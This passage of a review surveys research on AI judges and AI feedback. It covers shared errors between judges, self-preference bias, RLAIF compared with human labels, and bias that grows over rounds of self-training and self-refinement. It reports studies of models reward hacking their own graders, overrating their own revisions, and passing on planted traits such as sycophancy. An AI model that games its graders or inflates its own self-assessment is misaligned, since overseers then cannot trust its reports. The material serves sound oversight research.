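Beaumaster and Schrater estimated how many of the joint errors came from shared difficulty. A formula using only each teammate's difficulty and each model's accuracy predicted far more joint errors than would be expected if errors were independent. It explained all of the joint errors for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5.5 made 1.66 times as many as the formula predicted, so the part specific to the model was larger for Opus 5.5, the more accurate of the two.

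Knowing two models' developers and accuracy isn't enough to identify their shared blind spots, so a way to predict joint failure before running any test with known answers would be useful. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict it from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then ran pairs of responses through a file-compression program. Two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. To remove the effect of texts using the same characters, they repeated the comparison with the bytes shuffled and kept only the difference that depended on order.

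They then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of test questions, using only questions that at least one model got wrong. They left out agreement on right answers, which CAPA includes, because it does no harm. They estimated the chance level from the wrong answers of the other 36 models, to account for wrong options that many models choose. On all ten sets, pairs whose writing patterns differed more shared fewer errors. The correlation averaged −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning.

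The relationship is weak, and on six of the individual tests it could be due to chance. The excess of shared errors was 0.167 in the least diverse fifth of pairs and 0.086 in the most diverse fifth, on a scale like that of k, so even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way improves oversight.

### How much self-preference remains

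A judge is most similar to the model it evaluates when the two are the same model. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models comparing news summaries favoured their own, and linked this to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. Later studies added ground truth and counted a judge's vote for its own answer as bias only if the other answer was better.

Even so, a judge that got a question wrong often cannot tell which of two answers is right, so it may vote for the wrong one whoever wrote it. To correct for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how far the vote changed. When they reran four earlier studies this way, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those studies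 would have measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. With GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries about 20 points less support than it gave other models' worse summaries.

The average conceals some large effects. On MMLU, self-preference grew with size across the Qwen2.5 models:

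| Judge (parameters) | Average probability given to its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 54% | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 53% | 10.3 |
| 14 billion | 60% | 12.9 |
| 32 billion | 68% | 17.1 |
| 72 billion | 62% | 19.3 |

The figures for the largest model, the 72-billion-parameter judge, come from only 50 questions. It gave roughly 43% of its vote to other models' wrong answers, even when a right answer was also an option. Removing self-preference would not correct those mistakes, so the uncertainty is harmful in itself.

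Models can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether outputs met specific requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas. When an output had failed a requirement, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly passed an unrelated model's. On instruction-following, the ratio of the first rate to the second was above 1 for all but one judge, but usually only slightly, and it was statistically significant for just two. On code, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass a given test, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

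GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 without recognising its own programs and judging them leniently. Its failed programs probably contained subtle bugs, while weaker models' bugs were easier to spot. If it misread a problem when writing the program, it may well have misread it again when judging. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but their ratio for code does not separate a model's bias towards its own work from its failure to notice its own mistakes. Both affect the results when a developer uses a model to check itself.

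Hiding the author's name does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives a possible reason, citing work that links self-preference to how predictable a judge finds the text, which does not depend on a name.

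*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten judges' scores for their own and others' work. GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences. Self-preference is therefore real for some judges and tasks, but smaller and less general than early studies suggested, and part of what remains may be shared error.

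### Is a judge from another developer enough?

Using a judge from another developer prevents a model from favouring its own responses, and probably avoids some leniency towards related models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to reject responses from their own family, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's responses were.

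Changing developers does much less to reduce shared errors. Among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at an average of 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. At these judges' average error rate of 11%, a second judge would repeat 48% of the first one's mistakes if it came from a different developer, and 47% if both were Gemini models. The small models' numerical estimates also showed no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, who can also be wrong about surprising events.

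A much weaker judge is more independent but less accurate. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was 0.07. A small judge with an error rate of 34% would still repeat about 43% of a leading judge's mistakes because it is wrong so often, and it would dispute a third of the correct verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the panel's votes became equivalent to those of 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six leading judges alone and 93.3% for the best three.

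Mixing models of similar strength modestly reduced shared errors in the Hanabi experiment. In teams drawn from four Claude models, all members misread a teammate at the same time in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for teams of Opus 5.5 copies. This was despite the members of the mixed teams being less accurate individually. Mixing removed errors specific to one model but not those caused by difficulties the models shared.

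A developer can test a candidate judge more directly by collecting policy outputs that experts have found to be wrong and counting how many the judge accepts. With 100 such outputs, the measured acceptance rate is accurate to within about ten percentage points. The developer should also test the judge on correct outputs, since a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the first test.

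## Training on AI feedback compared with human feedback

A judge that repeats some of a policy's mistakes can still provide useful training labels if most of its verdicts are right. In the simplest form of RLAIF, a judge separate from the policy labels a set of comparisons once, and the policy trains on those labels. Labels from such judges have replaced tens of thousands of human labels at a time. It is hard to tell whether the policies also learned the judges' errors, and the answer depends partly on who scored the trained policy.

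### Replacing the harmlessness labels

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness, and even that part relied on some human work. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the model that answered them and revised its answers had already been trained on human labels for helpfulness.

At each turn of a conversation, crowdworkers saw replies from two models and chose the better one. This produced 10,274 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,135 on harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels.

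But the test favoured the models trained on AI labels. The human labels came from an earlier project that had asked workers only which reply was more harmful or harmless, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the reply that explained its objection when replies were equally harmless, so the models trained on human labels were judged by a standard they had not been trained to meet. Those models also started from a pretrained model, while the models trained on AI labels started from one already fine-tuned on revised answers. The experiment shows that training on AI labels can produce behaviour that people judge to be harmless, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

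The AI labels also had faults. Models trained on them for too long became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts.

### A direct comparison

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of label more evenly. They used existing sets of human comparisons for summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that Google's PaLM 2 Large gave to the same pairs. The policy was the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the baseline was that model after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations.

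Human raters then ranked the policies' answers. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy to the second. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels vs baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels vs human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
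| AI labels from a judge the size of the policy vs baseline | 68% (59%) | not tested |

On a harmless dialogue task, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

Length accounts for more than half of the trained policies' lead over the baseline on summaries. Their summaries averaged about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline, and raters tended to prefer longer summaries. Adjusting for length hardly changes the comparison between AI and human labels, because both policies had learned to write longer summaries.

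Labelling all of the roughly 92,000 comparisons in the summary data would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people, at Lee and colleagues' estimates of $0.06 and $0.67 per label. The price gap has since widened. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts a human comparison at $1 to more than $10 as of 2026, and an AI one at less than a cent. Lee and colleagues still needed human labels to choose the AI judge's instructions, which they did by checking its verdicts against 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons per task.

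With the best instructions, the judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in this dataset. The judge's figure may be higher because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been very confident, which are probably easier.

The reward model trained on AI labels was also worse than the one trained on human labels at predicting human preferences on new summaries (74.2% accuracy compared with 79.3%), but raters liked the policies trained with the two models equally. In another pair of runs, the more accurate reward model produced the less popular policy. A developer who compares only labels or reward models may therefore misjudge the resulting policies.

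### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argues that a policy trained on AI feedback may improve because the feedback comes from a stronger model than the earlier training data did. Many open models of the time first learned from demonstrations written by GPT-3.5 and then from comparisons labelled by GPT-4. Any gain in the second step could come from the feedback method or from GPT-4 being better than GPT-3.5.

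To separate the effect of AI feedback from that of the demonstrations, Sharma and colleagues trained several open models on the same prompts in different ways. In the usual method, the model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's comparisons of answers to the rest. For most models, this raised the win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 on every prompt. But for every model, imitating GPT-4's answers on every prompt, without feedback, worked as well as the usual method or better. When GPT-4 provided both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude led to the same conclusion.

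They explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A weak student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and a strong teacher's around the 80th. Feedback can only favour the best answers among those it compares. If the student wrote all of these, hardly any reach the teacher's level, so imitating the teacher works better.

Poor answers to compare are only part of the explanation, because the pretrained model mattered much more than whose answers the judge compared. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% after training on feedback about answers from its own family, and 68.5% when the answers came from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached only 47.6%, even with Mistral's answers.

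GPT-4 judged the answers for these win rates, using the same instructions as when it labelled the training data. This should have favoured training on feedback, which trains a policy to score well with that judge, so it is notable that feedback did not win. But it may also have favoured imitation, since a judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes the general problem that a trained model's score is inflated when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data. Human judges might have ranked the two methods differently.

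The finding does not apply when there is no stronger model to imitate. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the policy started as an exact copy of the judge that scored its answers, so imitating the judge would have taught it nothing new. Raters still preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time on helpful dialogue. Their summarization experiment with a judge the same size as the policy is less clear, because the baseline had learned from summaries written by Reddit users. Raters preferred the main AI-trained policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time, so better demonstrations might have produced much of the same gain.

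Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to using AI feedback to teach models to follow instructions. They expect human feedback to remain useful because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and they think AI feedback could still teach safe behaviour cheaply. AI feedback could also improve instruction-following more if the answers being compared include good ones and the labels are accurate. In scalable oversight, the judge is weaker than the policy, so training the policy to imitate the judge's answers is an unattractive alternative to using the judge's feedback.

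### Where AI labels match people

Current models are good at judging whether a single claim is true or supported. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgments matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers but rejected 8.5% of the right ones, often because they were hedged or incomplete. These figures exclude 147 answers that it first rejected and then accepted on a second look. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined whether claims made by AI search systems were supported. Three models each agreed with one human annotator on 90–95% of about 100 claims. On a separate set of 49 claims, two people agreed with each other 87.8% of the time.

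Finding every error in a longer text is harder for both people and models. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that annotators of medical answers missed both major and minor errors on a first pass. A model judge found more possible errors for reviewers to consider, but it could not replace the annotators. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people who marked errors in the same summaries often chose different passages, and the passages GPT-4o and Gemma 3 chose mostly overlapped with theirs even less.

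Agreement with people is a less useful standard on questions of value, because people disagree about them. One way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators is the alternative annotator test. At least three people score the same items, and the test checks, for each person, whether the model's scores are closer than that person's to the average of the others' scores. The model passes if it is closer in more than half of these comparisons. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) applied the test to its own judge model, which was closer in all of them.

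A model can pass such a test by giving a middle rating. Suppose three people rate a joke 1, 3 and 5 for offensiveness, and the model rates it 3. The first person's rating is three points from the average of the other two, which is 4, while the model's is only one point away. The same holds for the third person, and the model ties with the second. The model passes without representing the people at either end, and if all three share a prejudice, it can also pass by reproducing it.

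Requiring agreement has a similar drawback. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether models can spot cultural errors, recruited 44 native speakers from four countries and kept an error only if every person who checked it agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out possible errors on which people from the same country disagree. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) instead divides a limited number of human labels among personas with different preferences and uses AI labels for the remaining comparisons.

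Quantity can make up for some of the weakness of AI labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. For three of four base models, training on 25,000 GPT labels, which cost $29, gave better results than training on $316 worth of human labels. But the classifiers trained on GPT labels were over 90% confident in 11–30% of their errors, compared with 2–14% for those trained on human labels. A system that sends only uncertain cases to people would therefore catch fewer of their errors.

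### Combining human and AI labels

AI labels are cheap and human labels can correct them, but simply pooling the two often achieves little. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to the human ones for summaries, the policy was no better than with human labels alone. A few human labels also do little to offset a bias in many AI labels. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 80% of a set of pairs and people prefer it in 30%. If people label a tenth of the pairs and the judge labels the rest, 75% of the labels still favour the longer answer.

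Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the judge's bias instead. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is higher the worse the policy fits the labels. They correct it like this:

corrected loss = AI-label loss on the many pairs − (AI-label loss − human-label loss) on the few

This method is close to prediction-powered inference, but it recalculates the correction as the policy changes, so the correction affects what the policy learns. It also reweights the few human-labeled pairs if a different model wrote their answers. Xia and colleagues proved a bound in which the error from having few human labels shrinks as the judge agrees with people more often. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of pairs, 1,000 human labels limit this error about as well as 10,000 would without the judge.

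To test the method, the researchers had a small model continue film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of a set of labels at random to stand for AI labels, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the pairs. The policy beat its starting point 83.9% of the time with pooled labels, 93.3% with the correction and 96.1% with all true labels, so the correction recovered 77% of the gap. The "human" labels also came from GPT-4o mini. Because the flips were random, while a real judge's errors follow a pattern, the experiment did not test the systematic bias that the theory covers. If the people who supply the few labels make the same mistakes as the judge, the term in brackets is zero and the correction does nothing.

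Another approach is to send people only the pairs that the judge probably mislabelled. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a model label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They automatically flipped labels that the reward model disagreed with very strongly, had people relabel pairs with weaker disagreement, and repeated the process. On summaries and dialogue, this matched fully human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels.

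The method works because scattered mistakes conflict with the patterns in the rest of the labels. But the reward model learns a consistent bias as one of those patterns, so it agrees with the wrong labels, and people don't normally see those pairs. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the pairs where the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and they found no serious problem. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 40 pairs out of 40,000, so it could easily miss a rare bias.

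Human effort also seems to help most when it improves the AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding unchecked preference data to a reward model's training set barely improved its score, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points, the largest improvement of any step. Showing the labelling model similar examples that people had already checked added another 0.9 points.

### Scoring a trained model with another model

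Developers often use a model to score the trained policy as well, as Sharma and colleagues did. The score has the same parts as before, a true value and a bias, so once noise has averaged out:

measured gain = true gain + change in the scoring judge's bias towards the policy's answers

Suppose training raises a policy's average score from the labelling judge by 1 point, of which 0.4 is real improvement and 0.6 comes from a confident tone that the judge overrates. A scoring judge with the same bias will also measure a gain of 1, while a judge without it will measure 0.4. If the policy had instead become worse by 0.2 but gained 1.2 from its tone, the first scoring judge would still measure a gain of 1, while the second would measure a loss of 0.2. Adding test questions would not show which case produced the first judge's result. Win rates have the same problem because they count the answers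 that the judge scores higher.

Scoring with a judge from another developer helps only to the extent that its biases differ from those of the judge used in training, and the errors of leading judges from different developers are substantially correlated. Human raters are more likely to have different biases, so a gain that appears in the judge's scores but not in theirs may come from the judge's biases. They can still share some biases with the judge, as the preference for longer summaries suggests.

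Preference comparisons may also miss particular kinds of error. In reading summaries, Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, where the policy trained on AI labels did not, though the AI-trained policy wrote more run-on sentences. Annotators' ratings of 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the policies, but a sample that small would reveal only a large one. Measuring invented details requires checking each claim against the original post. For fields such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend preference labels from trained human experts.

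Using people only for evaluation takes far fewer human judgments than having them label the training data. Lee and colleagues collected about 18,000 human ratings to evaluate all their policies, compared with the 92,000 comparisons in the training data for summaries alone. An AI judge still had some influence on the results. Before the human evaluation, it compared four versions of each policy with the baseline, and the researchers used those comparisons and their own reading of a dozen examples to choose which version people would rate.

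## Experiments that follow a bias through rounds of AI feedback

One round of training can show that a policy has picked up a judge's bias, but researchers need several to see whether the bias then grows, levels off or fades. They have to measure the bias after each round with something outside the training loop, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers. They can plant a bias in a model or track one that arises on its own. Planted biases are easier to measure because researchers know what to look for, but biases that arise on their own are better evidence of what happens in ordinary training.

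### Planted traits over many cycles

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained open models to show seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy and cynicism about human nature. For each trait, they fine-tuned a model on examples, had it answer questions about personal dilemmas, and trained the next model on those answers. After each cycle, GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in any cycle from the fourth on, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model fine-tuned to show it.

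In one version, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous model's answers. The traits mostly faded or stayed the same, and with enough data one trait lasted 20 cycles without growing. Growth was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. In some runs that started from 24 examples of superstitious optimism, the trait became stronger, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the models wrote documents instead of answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs.

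Training on preferences gave a different result. The team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. When each cycle continued from the latest model, traits often grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits grew in only one configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a lot of data per cycle, and they stopped growing after the second cycle.

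This agrees with the earlier toy calculation, in which the effect of a biased judge built up over rounds only with a moving reference. However, no judge compared the answers here, and the latest model's answer won automatically, as if a judge always favoured the trait. The experiment therefore shows what constant favouritism can do, but not how often real judges are that consistent.

Roe and colleagues also found that the text tended to get worse as a trait grew. In one imitation run, the superstitious answers turned into strings of emojis. The researchers see this as a natural deterrent, since nobody would want to use such a model. But with DPO, most answers about luck stayed coherent while the trait grew, so a developer can't rely on bad writing as a warning. Roe and colleagues also note that the earlier experiment in which political bias intensified over rounds used GPT-2, a small model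 from 2019.

### Policies that grade their own answers

In self-rewarding training, a model writes answers, grades them and trains on its own grades. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. They ran two such rounds, the second starting from the model produced by the first.

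| | Before self-grading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

By these measures, the policy became better at both judging and writing. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred those from later versions. But the answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain, and they left reward hacking for later work. The test of judging also used answers written by people, so it could not show whether the model had started scoring its own long answers too highly, and those were the answers it graded in training.

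*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that smaller models, with about seven billion parameters, may improve less after several rounds, and suggests that bias accumulates in their grades. One cause it identifies is that the model must prefer one of two answers even when they are equally good, and then trains on that arbitrary choice as if it were certain.

Wang and colleagues address this by having the previous round's model rank the same answers. If the two rankings agree at a rate of 0.8, training treats the preferred answer as better with 80% confidence instead of 100%. This should reduce the effect of arbitrary choices, and they report better-aligned models and more consistent grades. The method does less to correct a lasting bias. If two successive versions of a model both overrate confident answers, their rankings will agree and the biased labels will keep their full weight.

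Another proposed fix, Meta-Rewarding, trains the model to judge answers as well as write them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a process in which the model also judges its own judgements, and training explicitly counteracts the preference for long answers. The length correction addresses a known bias, but the model can miss unknown ones because it has the same blind spots when it checks its judgements as when it makes them.

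Repeating the grading does not solve this either. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* cites Ratchet, a method for AI systems that build a library of skills and discard those that fail. Once the judge marks failures as successes often enough, more trials no longer reliably show which skills to discard.

### Grading against physicians' criteria

Self-grading has worked better with detailed criteria. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark whose criteria come from physicians. Each conversation had about 11 criteria. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and decided which criteria each answer met. An answer's reward was the points it earned divided by the points available. The grader changed along with the model throughout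 training, which made ten passes through the data.

On 1,000 harder conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the final grader, the score rose from 0.147 to 0.500 in the best run. A policy trained with a frozen copy of the starting model as its grader reached 0.446. A policy can learn to exploit a frozen grader, but a grader that changes with the policy might drift towards the policy's errors. Ye and colleagues found no sign of such drift, as the changing grader's agreement with physicians on a fixed benchmark did not fall.

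The physicians' criteria probably helped, because the model only had to judge whether an answer met a stated requirement, not decide what good medical advice contains. Even so, the starting model graded generously, giving its own answers to the harder conversations an average of 0.288, about twice GPT-4.1's score. Training also made answers longer, as in the experiment with Llama 2, and less concise, clear and readable. If the physicians' criteria give little weight to readability, a policy can gain more from adding content than it loses from writing badly.

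A policy's confidence in its answers can also serve as its reward, so it doesn't have to grade them. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had models write ten chains of reasoning for each question and preferred those that ended in the most confident answers. They measured confidence by the gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer. After one round, the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 54% to 61% on common-sense questions.

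Van Niekerk and colleagues looked for growing bias by having GPT-4o compare the trained and original models' answers to prompts that test for excessive caution. GPT-4o preferred the trained models' answers 51–52% of the time, and they concluded that training on reasoning tasks had not amplified bias. This is a weak test, because a judge can choose each model's answers about equally often even when the two models have different biases. They also warn that training may reinforce confident errors, and that a policy could drift from human intentions over repeated rounds.

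### Self-refinement without training

A model can also go through rounds of feedback without any change to its weights. In self-refinement, it writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, often several times. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) followed six models through up to ten revisions and measured how far each model's score for its own work exceeded the true quality. The models were not prompted to overrate their work. In the translation task, they translated from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, and kept a revision only if they scored it higher.

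The true scores came mainly from a program that compares translations with a reference. As a check, one graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after the ten revisions. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its last by 14.6. The excess rose from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, which had little room to overrate itself further. The translations became more fluent, but their quality, as scored by the student, did not measurably improve.

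GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes but no longer do. Its first translation was about four rats that had developed diabetes, and GPT-4 scored it −11, where 0 is perfect. After two revisions, the translation was still about four rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 now scored it 0, while the human score was still −11.

Part of this growth could come from the rule for accepting revisions. Suppose a model makes ten revisions, all as good as the original, and its scores are right on average but vary randomly by about 3 points. If it keeps whichever version scores highest, it will overrate that version by almost 5 points on average. Scoring the final version again would remove this random error, but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

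The bias also grows when a model picks the best of many answers to train on. Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B choose among its own translations, though they didn't then train it on them. It overrated a single translation by 8.8 points on average and the best of 32 by 20.9. In the experiments with repeated revision, the bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after the fifth step. The bias of the two smaller models kept growing over the ten steps, so the experiments don't show where it would settle.

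In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times, with the same model as author and judge. Three people scored each version from 1 to 10, using the same written criteria as the judge. GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 rated the revisions much higher than the humans did. By the last revision, human scores were falling while GPT-3.5's stayed high. GPT-3.5 and the raters agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and human scores for them rose again in later rounds.

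Much of the inflation came from the conversation history. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. Scores were inflated when author and judge had seen the same number of earlier versions, and more so when both had seen three than when both had seen one. When the numbers differed, the gap from human scores was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to exploit the same misreading of the criteria.

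A developer can therefore remove some of the bias simply by giving the judge a fresh context. This may not be enough, because the models in the translation experiments saw only the latest version or feedback at each step and still overrated themselves more over time. Both studies used old models, and the better ones were less biased.

### When feedback is worse than none

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared answers revised using a judge's report with answers revised without one. Their "blind" judge was missing material that the answer had to comply with. On a test of instruction-following, for example, it received the answer but not the instructions, which could set a word limit or require certain keywords. The model that wrote the answer still had the instructions when it revised the answer using the judge's report. The researchers then used a program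 or an answer key to check the revised answer.

| After one revision | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Report from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Ground-truth report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

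On instruction-following, the blind judge's reports led the model to fix 90 failed requirements and break 331 that it had met. With no report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 requirements, and the model broke the others while changing something else. On arithmetic, however, simply telling the model to revise did the most damage. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check an answer by rereading the instructions, but has nothing else to consult once it has finished a calculation.

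Another experiment repeated the process for three rounds on 300 of the instruction-following answers. With the blind judge, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after the first round, 70.6% after the second and 68.3% after the third. With no report, it ended at 89.9%. With a judge that saw the instructions, it ended at about 92.6%, with hardly any gain in the last round. Acting on only the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage from one round by about 60%.

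A judge that shares the policy's blind spot would probably approve the policy's errors, whereas the blind judge did harm mainly by objecting to things that were right. This could also happen in deployment, where a judge may see a user's request but not the developer's other instructions. When the researchers hid only those other instructions, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind feedback again lowered scores on all three tests, while feedback from a judge that had the material raised them all.

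### Biases that pass between related models

Using a new model in each round does not necessarily stop a bias from carrying over, because models are often trained on one another's outputs. *Preference Leakage* found that judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself, by a model it was derived from or one derived from it, or by another model in the same family. This bias is harder to detect than other known biases in model judges, and it is easy to overlook because the judge has no direct connection to the answers it scores.

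Traits can even pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the obsession too, naming the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in an open Qwen model.

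Cloud and colleagues did not see this transfer when the teacher and student started from different base models. When a developer trains each generation of a model on the last one's outputs, the teacher and student do share a base model, and reading the outputs may not reveal the trait. But the researchers planted the trait and followed it for only one generation, so the experiments don't show that it would grow over several. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

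### Removing a bias from the reward model

If developers know about a bias, they can try to remove it from the reward model before training the policy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this by adding training data in which an answer with an exaggerated version of the unwanted feature is ranked below one without it. In the earlier toy model, halving the bias the judge adds each round halves the level at which the policy's bias settles.

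Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, changed finished reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part that encodes length, the team averaged these lists over long correct answers and over short correct answers, took the difference and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they then removed:

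corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how strongly the direction is present in an answer. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected list is (0, 4). The reward model then computes its score from the corrected list.

Researchers tested five reward models for several unprompted biases. The oldest model preferred long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to eliminate that preference, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The models were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. They were about 23% less accurate at picking right answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

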